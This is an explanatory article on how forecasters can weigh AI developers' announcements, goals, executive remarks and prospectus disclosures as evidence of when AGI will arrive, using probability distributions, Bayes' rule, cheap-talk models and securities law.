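# AI developers' announcements as evidence of when AGI will arrive, and what "AGI" means in such forecasts

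## Developers' announcements and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental work, though experts disagree about the exact threshold. A few companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. These developers, also called labs, often say publicly when they expect AGI or something close to it. They also announce the computing capacity they are buying and the models they plan to train. Outside forecasters have to decide how much weight to give these statements as evidence of when AGI will arrive.

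One of the best-known examples comes from the recommendations for a national AI plan that Anthropic sent the White House on 6 March 2025. Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", its term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its website summary of the submission was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission's introduction, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029.

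The three sentences are compatible, but they differ a good deal in strength. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving by the end of 2027 can honestly write that it "could" come "as soon as" then. "We expect" normally means more likely than not. "Will be built" expresses certainty, though it allows about two more years. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, found that some of Anthropic's statements sounded like a probability above 50% and others like a substantial chance of perhaps 25% or more. It used about 50% as a working assumption. An official who read the three sentences could fairly have concluded that a well-informed company took the prospect of such AI within two years seriously, but would have had to supply the probability, because Anthropic had left it out.

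### Five kinds of statement

Anthropic's submission is a capability forecast, a claim about what AI will be able to do by some date. Developers make at least four other kinds of statement that bear on AGI timelines, the forecasters' term for predictions of when AGI will arrive. It helps to distinguish them because a company can be right about one and wrong about another.

A developer may announce a purchase of computing capacity or a planned training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security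 of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders learn from this roughly when a run will start, but nothing about what the finished model will do.

Purchases are even harder to interpret. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That capacity need not all go into training, and Anthropic noted in its 2025 submission that running finished models for customers would take substantial power on top of what training needs.

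Developers also publish dated internal goals. In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It used "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher due in 2028 is a much bigger step, since such a system could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

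A company's goal is hard to interpret as evidence because the company may or may not expect to meet it, and rarely says which. OpenAI also assessed for itself whether it had met its goal, though its report includes details that help outsiders judge that assessment. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. That fits the definition, which allows for human direction, but a reader who had pictured an intern working alone for days would have overestimated the agents' independence.

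Executives' remarks are the most common kind and usually the least precise, but some include a date and a rough probability. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it is "more likely than not" that, by the end of 2028, people will be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it will do so with no human help. Clark called this "my prediction". His colleagues may not share it, and interview remarks don't go through a process for agreeing on a company view.

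The last kind is a disclosure that the law, or the company's own safety policy, requires. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks of its business in a prospectus. Some of these warnings carry no information about dates. For example, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in its first filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's later disclosures about a threshold in its safety policy are more useful. The threshold is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that Anthropic wrote in one amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and in the next, filed on 10 November 2026, that it had determined that it had met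 it.

Anthropic said it based that determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model does not meet the threshold. Zinner saw no contradiction, since the assessment concerns a single model and the disclosure concerns the direction of the company's research. Still, a formal disclosure that a reader might take for a report of fact can contain a forecast.

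Developers often announce research goals or forecasts together with plans or projections for computing capacity and power. Altman's research goals came with a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing capacity. Anthropic's submission paired its forecast of powerful AI with a projection that training a single leading model would draw about five gigawatts by 2027. The forecast could fail even if all the power stations were built on time, or come true even if they were not.

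### The median and the most likely year

Redwood had to guess at a probability because Anthropic gave a date without one. A full timeline is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all the dates when AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never will. Here is an invented example for a forecaster writing at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
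|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| 2032 | 6% | 66% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 78% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | – |

The most likely single year, which statisticians call the mode, is 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The running total passes 50% late in 2030, so the median is about two years after the mode. This forecaster can truthfully say "2028 is the most likely year" and also "AGI will probably not be here by the end of 2028", since the chance of that is 72%. A newspaper that prints only the first statement will mislead its readers. (An average date is of no use here. If there is any chance at all of "never", the average does not exist.)

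The median is later than the most likely year because the distribution cannot extend earlier than the start of the forecast but can extend decades later. If the forecaster grows more doubtful and moves five percentage points from 2029 and five from 2030 into the last row, the most likely year is still 2028, but the median shifts to the end of 2031.

How AI progresses is another reason for the tail. In a discussion on its blog, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that computing capacity and human research labor grow more slowly the further ahead one projects. If AGI has not come while both are growing fast, each later year adds less of the computing capacity and labor that might produce it, so the remaining probability is spread thinly over many years.

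Readers easily confuse a forecaster's most likely year with the median. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year in the title for the forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

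They have since published and revised median forecasts. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author who used the same model and much the same evidence, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

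Forecasters who do not want to print a whole distribution often give two dates, one by which they think AGI has a 25% chance of arriving and one for 50%. The gap between the dates roughly measures the distribution's tail. In the invented table, the dates are 2028 and 2030. On Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, they were 2029 and 2033 in February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The review also cites a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, now mostly of historical interest, whose dates were the early 2030s and 2047. The two groups differ by only a few years on the 25% date but by fourteen years on the 50% date.

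As worded, Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027" could be the date by which it sees a 25% chance of arrival, its most likely date or its median.

### Compute, time horizon and calibration

Forecasters use a few measured quantities to estimate from a developer's announcement when AGI will arrive. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Kokotajlo and colleagues give about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from 2023, nearly seventy times as many.

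Counting only the operations used in training understates progress, because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. If a developer performs ten times as many operations as before, with algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the growth in operations from chip orders and electricity contracts, but companies usually keep their efficiency gains secret.

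Neither number measures what a model can do, so many forecasters use the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation group METR applies to software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person five hours.

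The success rate and the choice of tasks can change a time horizon enormously, so a headline figure that omits the success rate is close to meaningless. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in 2026, forecast a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of that year on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same kind of task at 90% reliability, the forecast was closer to hours or days.

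The AI Futures Project has combined these quantities in a model of when the Automated Coder will arrive. Its forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would require, then estimated when a leading developer would have that much. An announced training run can confirm or correct the projected growth in compute, but it cannot be used to check the estimated requirement, which accounts for much of the uncertainty.

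A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so about seven in ten of the things they call 70% likely occur. A single miss is therefore limited evidence of poor calibration. If Anthropic did mean 50%, then, as Redwood Research observed, its forecast had a substantial chance of failing even if the company's judgment was sound. Five independent forecasts at 50% that all failed would be stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster would miss all five only about one time in thirty-two. A forecast that something "could" happen can't be scored, because it states no probability.

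### Definitions and the three views

These announcements and forecasts use "AGI" to mean different things. The broad sense, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work, is enough to follow the debate, but rival definitions set quite different thresholds. Metaculus includes robotic skills in its definition, while Anthropic avoids the term in its submission and sets the threshold at the level of a Nobel Prize winner.

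People treat developers' statements in three ways. Some rely on them because the companies' staff see the next generation of models before anyone else. Others discount them because companies that need to raise enormous sums benefit from exciting predictions, and because people who think AGI is near are more likely to join those companies. 80,000 Hours accepts both points. A third group treats a developer's statement as a hypothesis and tests it against measured trends, such as the growth of time horizons.

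Few forecasters hold any of these views in pure form. The AI Futures Project bases its timelines mainly on measured trends. But its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists, among its reasons for shorter timelines, that some company researchers the project respects keep predicting earlier dates for automated AI research than the project does. The project did not put much weight on their claims, but wrote that "it does count for something".

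## The case for relying on what developers say

Some people would give company researchers' claims far more weight than the AI Futures Project did. They argue that developers see the evidence first and decide how to spend much of the money that makes AI more capable. They also argue that developers plan their businesses around their forecasts, which suggests the forecasts are sincere, and that developers have predicted recent progress better than most academics did. If all of this is right, an outsider who expects AGI much later than Anthropic or Google DeepMind does has to explain why someone with less information should have the better forecast.

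### What developers see first

A developer's staff can work with a model before the public knows it exists. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours review of the year's evidence up to July, Wiblin treated the result as a possible sign that AI was beginning to produce new ideas. OpenAI's researchers could draw that conclusion before anyone else had heard of the proof.

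Wiblin's review also gives an example of an expert without such access misjudging progress. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the general change of mood to one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's researchers had trained it, so they could probably have known in October that the criticism would soon be out of date.

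Developers also know what they have tried and abandoned, while the public mostly sees what worked well enough to release. If a training method stops producing gains, the people running the experiments find out first, and outsiders may not find out until a disappointing model is released.

### The money and plans behind the forecasts

Developers partly control what they are forecasting. Wiblin estimated that the industry would make about $600 billion of capital investments in AI in 2026, and developers choose which skills to train with the computing capacity they get. He explained that they have worked most on coding because software can check automatically whether code works, customers pay well for it, and it helps with AI research. Someone who knows a company's priorities can therefore better predict what its models will learn next.

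In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI research. OpenAI had set a goal of building a research intern, Anthropic was publishing work on automated alignment researchers, and a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate the field. Clark argued that with so much money behind the goal, "we should surely expect at least some progress". That conclusion is modest, and nobody can infer from a budget how much progress to expect. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up the company's research.

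A forecast is more believable when the people making it stand to lose something if they are wrong. OpenAI's goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Redwood Research, said that "we of course make plans around it internally". He added that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Anthropic put Clark in charge of an institute whose agenda includes how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a sudden and very rapid self-improvement of AI, to test how company leaders, boards and governments make decisions. Axios remarked that labs don't draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away, but also called the institute "a positioning play". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that Google DeepMind launched its own institute in September 2026 on the premise that AGI is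 close.

All this is weaker evidence than it looks. An institute that prepares for AGI makes sense mainly if AGI might be near, but it costs so little that a large company could set one up even if it thought AGI was probably far off. Computing capacity is very expensive, but buying it can make sense without AGI. Wiblin thought the industry could become profitable if current trends continued for another couple of years. Anthropic's computing commitments of roughly $800 billion therefore show that it expects enormous demand for its models, and that expectation is compatible with AGI arriving in 2028 or in 2040.

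### Five groups of forecasters

The premise about past accuracy is easier to check. 80,000 Hours compared the dates by which company leaders and four other groups saw a 25% chance of AGI. Two of the other groups consist of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting political and economic events.

| Group, with date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
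|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders (January 2025) | 2026 | Earliest sight of coming models; most accurate of late | Likely to be optimists about AI; gain from hype; not trained forecasters; past predictions too early; AGI not clearly defined |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection bias | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
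| Metaculus forecasters (January 2025) | 2027 | Skilled at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Apparently selected for interest in AI; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | 2047 | Skilled at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the 2023 AI boom; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Samotsvety, a superforecasting team (2023) | About 2029 | Extremely good record; know more about AI | Selected for thinking AI matters; near-term skill may not carry over |

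The dates are not directly comparable, because the groups answered in different years and had different definitions of AGI in mind. Some are also old. Metaculus forecasters had moved their 25% date from 2027 to 2029 by February 2026, and 80,000 Hours suspected that the published researchers would give earlier dates if asked again.

80,000 Hours lists the strengths and weaknesses of each group of forecasters, and credits only the company leaders with having been the most right recently. The researchers said in 2022 that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made predictions about the growth of training compute that soon proved wrong. 80,000 Hours still judged the leaders too optimistic, and expected progress to be slower than they say, "but maybe only by a few years".

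Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is a more recent comparison that reached a similar conclusion. It checked forecasts against 18 months of results and found that a reader who took company leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Academics had underestimated the pace of progress, sometimes wildly. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions with million-dollar prizes. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

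Forecasts by developers' leaders can be useful even if they are usually too early. Readers can correct for that error as long as its size stays roughly the same.

### What Clark and Hassabis said in 2026

Clark's essay of 4 May 2026 has the most carefully worded of the year's forecasts. He wrote that "there's a likely chance (60%+)" of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026. He thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least among models well short of the most capable. The most capable models cost far more and take a great deal of human work.

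Clark also put the chance by 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If that means by the end of 2027, he gave 2028 alone about as much probability as the whole period before it.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (quoted in Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Earlier in 2026, he had said three to five years. Before that, he had long said at least five to ten, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Kanchwala cautioned that other outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts.

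Some of this shortening only reflects the passage of time. Three to five years from January 2026 is early 2029 to early 2031, and two to three years from October 2026 is late 2028 to late 2029. Hassabis therefore moved the near end of his forecast a few months earlier and the far end more than a year earlier.

Clark and Hassabis give similar dates for different events. Clark predicted the automation of one field, AI research, while Hassabis predicted AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

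Todd's correction amounts to multiplying the time a leader predicts by between one and three. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years then becomes a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But Todd based the rule on predictions about the next few months, and it may not hold for longer ones.

### How far ahead private knowledge reaches

The argument is weakest here, because seeing a model early helps a developer only until everyone else sees it too. Clark was forecasting two years and eight months ahead, and Wiblin expects developers to train a new largest-ever model from scratch every year or two. At least one such model, and perhaps two, would probably arrive before Clark's deadline, and nobody at Anthropic could have tested them in May 2026.

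Anthropic's results from that spring show how quickly an inside view can mislead. The company scores its models on an internal index that combines many benchmarks, and its progress had been steady for two years. Then, with Claude Mythos Preview, the index rose in three months by about as much as it would previously have risen in six. Wiblin observed that AGI would have arrived twice as fast if that pace had lasted. But over the next two months, as Anthropic developed Mythos Preview into its successor, progress seemed to return to the old rate, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research.

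Wiblin favours the explanation that Mythos was simply a much bigger model, rumoured to be about five times the size of the previous generation, and that Anthropic trained it earlier than the trend would have predicted. Two measurements taken two months apart can't show whether he is right. If he is, someone who saw only the test scores would have drawn the wrong lesson from them, however early they saw them. Anthropic's researchers knew the model's size and may have avoided that mistake. That knowledge would have helped them understand the jump, but it told them little about later models.

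Outsiders sometimes forecast AI progress well without private knowledge, even over periods as short as a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median answers to a survey with the year's results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, the median prediction was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, respondents underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

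Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions its author made in mid-January 2026, including one for the 50% time horizon on software tasks. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too low. A developer's employee who had tested the upcoming models in January might well have avoided the error.

Expertise without private information seems to add less. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, in the tournament behind the superforecasters' row in the table, neither individual superforecasters nor subject experts beat a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a formula, so the result may not apply to a field moving as fast as AI. It still gives some reason to doubt that knowing a subject well is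 enough to forecast it several years ahead.

Clark wrote that he had reached his view by looking at "all the publicly available information", mainly research papers and released products, and he did not claim to know more than outsiders. Some of that evidence came from developers, such as the results of a test in which Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Once Anthropic has published such figures, outsiders can assess them as well as Clark can.

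Early access to the next model would do little to resolve the main uncertainty in Clark's forecast. He thought AI could already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but could not yet invent radically new ideas. His 60% estimate depends on how far the field can advance by scaling up existing methods and fixing what breaks, and on whether models become more creative as they get larger. Researchers inside and outside the companies can reasonably disagree about both.

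Insiders disagree about timelines, even within one company. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's analysis of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027, did not know of anyone at Anthropic except Clark and Amodei who expected it that soon. If internal evidence pointed clearly to early 2027, more of the people who worked with it every day should have reached the same forecast.

Amodei and Clark may have seen things that most of their colleagues had not, and Greenblatt was describing people he knew of, not reporting a survey. He also thought that many of Anthropic's staff expected powerful AI only somewhat later than the company did. The staff's disagreement is therefore a good reason to doubt the company's date, but a much weaker reason to doubt that powerful AI could arrive within several years.

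## The case for discounting what developers say

People who discount developers' forecasts think companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably say that AGI is near whether or not it is, even if no one is lying. They conclude that such statements should change an outsider's forecast only a little. They give four reasons. Predicting early dates attracts money, staff and attention. People who expect AGI soon choose to work at these companies. Executives share evidence and repeat one another. Much of what developers say is too vague to be proved wrong.

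### Money, recruitment, repetition and vagueness

A company raising money gains a lot if investors expect AGI soon, because they pay less for a profit the longer they have to wait for it. An investor who wants a 15% annual return would pay about 66 cents today for a dollar due in three years, but only 12 cents for a dollar due in fifteen. If most of a company's value depended on what it would earn from AGI, persuading investors that AGI was three years away instead of fifteen would make the company worth about five times as much.

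Anthropic's value seems to depend partly on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October 2026 filing makes this the core of the business plan and says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Predicting early dates also helps with recruitment, since a researcher who thinks the decisive work will happen within three years has a reason to join now. Early dates also get the attention of officials, which is useful to a company that recommends policies to the White House, as Anthropic did.

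Incentives like these can change what people believe as well as what they say. An executive who spends every week explaining to investors why AGI is close may well come to believe it. Evidence that developers are sincere, such as Pachocki's remark that OpenAI plans internally around its dates, therefore only partly removes the reason to discount their forecasts.

Recruitment can skew opinion within a company even if everyone there is honest. Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified researchers, and 200 of them expect AGI soon. If 40% of those 200 join one developer, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the developer will have 80 people who expect AGI soon and 40 who don't. Two-thirds of its staff will hold a view that one-fifth of the field holds, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The real effect may be weaker, since Anthropic's staff disagree about timelines. But Greenblatt thought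 many of them expected powerful AI only somewhat later than the company did, as you would expect if it mostly attracted people with short timelines.

Executives at different companies read the same papers, so their forecasts aren't independent. Clark's essay cited OpenAI's goal of building a research intern as one reason to expect progress, and the AI Futures Project gives some weight to what company researchers predict. Anyone who treats Clark's forecast, OpenAI's goals and the project's median as three separate pieces of evidence is counting some of the same opinions more than once.

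Vague wording protects a forecaster whatever happens. Anthropic wrote to the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" 2027, so it can claim to have predicted such AI if it arrives that year and point to the word "could" if it doesn't. Without a precise definition of the term, a company can also argue afterwards about whether some system qualified. Forecasters who can't be proved wrong have less reason to be careful.

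### How far one statement should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much these reasons matter. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a developer is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, which is odds of 0.25, and a developer then says that it will. The forecaster thinks the developer would have a 90% chance of saying so if it were true and a 60% chance if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the new probability is 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%.

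A more careful speaker, who would make the same statement falsely only 20% of the time, would have a much larger effect. The table also includes the opposite case, a speaker who gives a later date. All the numbers are invented.

| Speaker and statement | Probability of the statement if AGI is within three years | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Forecast moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
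| Eager developer: "within three years" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Careful speaker: "within three years" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Eager developer: "later than that" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |

The difference between 27% and 53% comes entirely from how often the speaker would wrongly give an early date. The 0.6 covers every reason a developer might say "within three years" when AGI is further off, including exaggeration for investors, sincere overconfidence and copying a rival. People who rely on developers' private knowledge are in effect arguing that the figure is closer to 0.2. The obvious way to estimate the figure is to look at how past predictions turned out.

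Now suppose that two more executives, both as eager as the first, also say "within three years". If all three reached that view independently, a forecaster should multiply the original odds by 1.5 three times, which gives odds of 0.84 and a probability of 46%. If the second and third simply repeat the first, they add no evidence and the probability stays at 27%. If each of them has an even chance of repeating the first and otherwise judges independently, the probability is about 35%. A forecaster who ignores the repetition could therefore end up much too confident, even if they have judged each executive correctly.

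A forecaster can make the same mistake with a single speaker by counting evidence twice. Someone who has already studied the public papers and benchmark results behind Clark's forecast should not count them again just because Clark found them persuasive. His forecast adds only his judgment of what they mean.

Hedged statements have likelihood ratios close to 1. For example, a developer might have a 95% chance of saying that AGI "could" arrive within three years if it will, and a 90% chance of saying so if it won't. The statement would then raise the 20% forecast only to 21%.

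A late date from the eager developer lowers the forecast from 20% to 6%, twice as far as an early date raises it, because such a developer would rarely give a late date if AGI were close. Anyone who discounts an eager developer's early dates therefore has to take its late ones seriously. For the same reason, an early date deserves more weight from someone who used to give later ones, as Hassabis did, than from an executive who has always said "soon". His change is weaker evidence if he made it mainly because his peers did.

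### Costless talk by an interested speaker

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models what an audience can learn from someone who knows more than it does but wants to influence it. A sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both of them. Economists call the message "cheap talk" because sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender, in effect, reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

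To apply the simplest version of the model to AGI dates, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years and the developer knows when. The audience wants to plan for the right date, and its loss grows with the square of its error. The developer wants the audience to plan for a date two years too early, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from that earlier date. Its bias is 0.1, because two years is a tenth of the range.

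Exact dates can't be credible here. If the audience believed them, a developer that knew AGI was ten years away would say eight. Once the audience learned to add two years, the developer would say six, and the dates would soon carry no information. Broad categories can remain credible, because a developer that said "soon" when it believed "late" would often shift the audience's plans further than it wanted.

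With a bias of *b*, *N* different messages can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For a bias of 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so at most two can be credible. These are "soon" and "late", and the line between them falls at 14 years, so "soon" means any time in the next 14 years.

The line falls at 14 years because a developer that knows AGI is exactly that far away has no reason to prefer either message. It wants the audience to plan for year 12. An audience that hears "soon" plans for year 7, the middle of the range from 0 to 14, and one that hears "late" plans for year 17. Both are five years from year 12. If AGI is closer than 14 years, the developer prefers to say "soon".

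Without any message, the audience would plan for year 10, and its typical error (the root mean square) would be 5.8 years. The message reduces that error to 3.5 years. But in this model, a developer that says "March 2028" reveals no more than one that says "soon". This hurts a developer with real news most, because one that knows AGI is two years away can't distinguish itself from one that expects AGI in 13 years.

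The result depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the developer wanted the audience to be wrong by less than 20 months, a third message could be credible. With a bias of five years or more, nothing the developer said would carry information. The model also assumes that the audience knows the size of the bias and that the developer speaks only once. Real companies make forecasts year after year to people who can remember the earlier ones, which gives the companies some reason to be accurate.

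### Purchases and safety policies

Audiences can learn more from a speaker when lying would hurt that speaker. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) describes a continuum with cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty, at one end. At the other end, people can keep quiet but can't lie, because others can verify what they say. An interview about AGI is close to cheap talk, while a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce is close to the verifiable end.

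But an expensive statement is informative only if it costs more when it is false than when it is true. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report on the October filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at $750 billion, a little below Mowshowitz's figure. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic misses certain obligations, it could default on other agreements. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, so it will have to find more than four-fifths of the money elsewhere.

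That is a serious bet on demand rather than on AGI, and Anthropic told investors that it had underestimated its computing needs in the past. Suppose a company had a 90% chance of signing such contracts if AGI were within three years and an 80% chance if it weren't. The purchase would raise the 20% forecast only to 22%. A purchase that made sense only if AGI came by 2029 would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need the payment schedule and the company's own revenue forecasts to recognize one.

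If a company's safety policy promises extra safeguards once its AI passes some threshold, announcing that the AI has passed it brings extra work and perhaps delay. This is a reason to take Anthropic's November disclosure about its threshold for accelerated research more seriously than the same claim in an interview. But Anthropic wrote the policy, can change it, and decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. Investors may also welcome the announcement if they have read that the business depends on AI building better AI. Anthropic therefore has reasons to announce both too late, to avoid the extra work, and too early, to help the share sale, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which is stronger.

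### Forecasts in a share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time has to file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document misstates an important fact or omits a necessary one. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the statement, according to *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11*, by the law firm Hunton. An executive's interview is not part of a registration statement, so Section 11 doesn't cover it.

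Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, which Congress added in 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a public company's forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. The law also protects the company if investors can't prove that the people responsible knew the forecast was false or misleading. But it covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it doesn't protect the forecasts in Anthropic's October 2026 filing.

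An older SEC regulation, Rule 175, does cover first-time registration statements. It protects a forecast unless someone shows that the company made it without a reasonable basis or in bad faith (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). It applies only to financial projections, management's plans and objectives, statements about future economic performance, and the assumptions behind them. "We plan to build an automated researcher by 2028" would probably count as a plan, but "AGI will arrive by 2028" fits these categories less easily, unless the company presents it as an assumption behind its plans or revenue figures.

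The rule may not matter much in practice. Rose (2022), in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, points out that a forecast made in good faith and on a reasonable basis isn't a misstatement, even if it turns out to be wrong. The Supreme Court took a similar view of opinions in 2015, in a case that pension funds had brought against Omnicare (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council*, 2015). An opinion in a registration statement doesn't create liability just because it proves wrong. It can if the company didn't sincerely hold it, or if the company left out important facts about how it reached the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the funds had identified a specific omitted fact of this kind.

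If a developer wrote in its prospectus, "We believe AI will automate most AI research by 2028," and that didn't happen, people who bought its shares would have no claim on that ground alone. They might have one if the executives had privately expected 2035, or if the company had left out an internal study that pointed to 2035. So the law discourages insincere forecasts and forecasts with no real basis. It does nothing about honest forecasts by people who joined the company because they were optimists, or who all trusted the same misleading evidence. A forecast with a date deserves more weight in a prospectus than in an interview, mainly because it is less likely to be a sales pitch.

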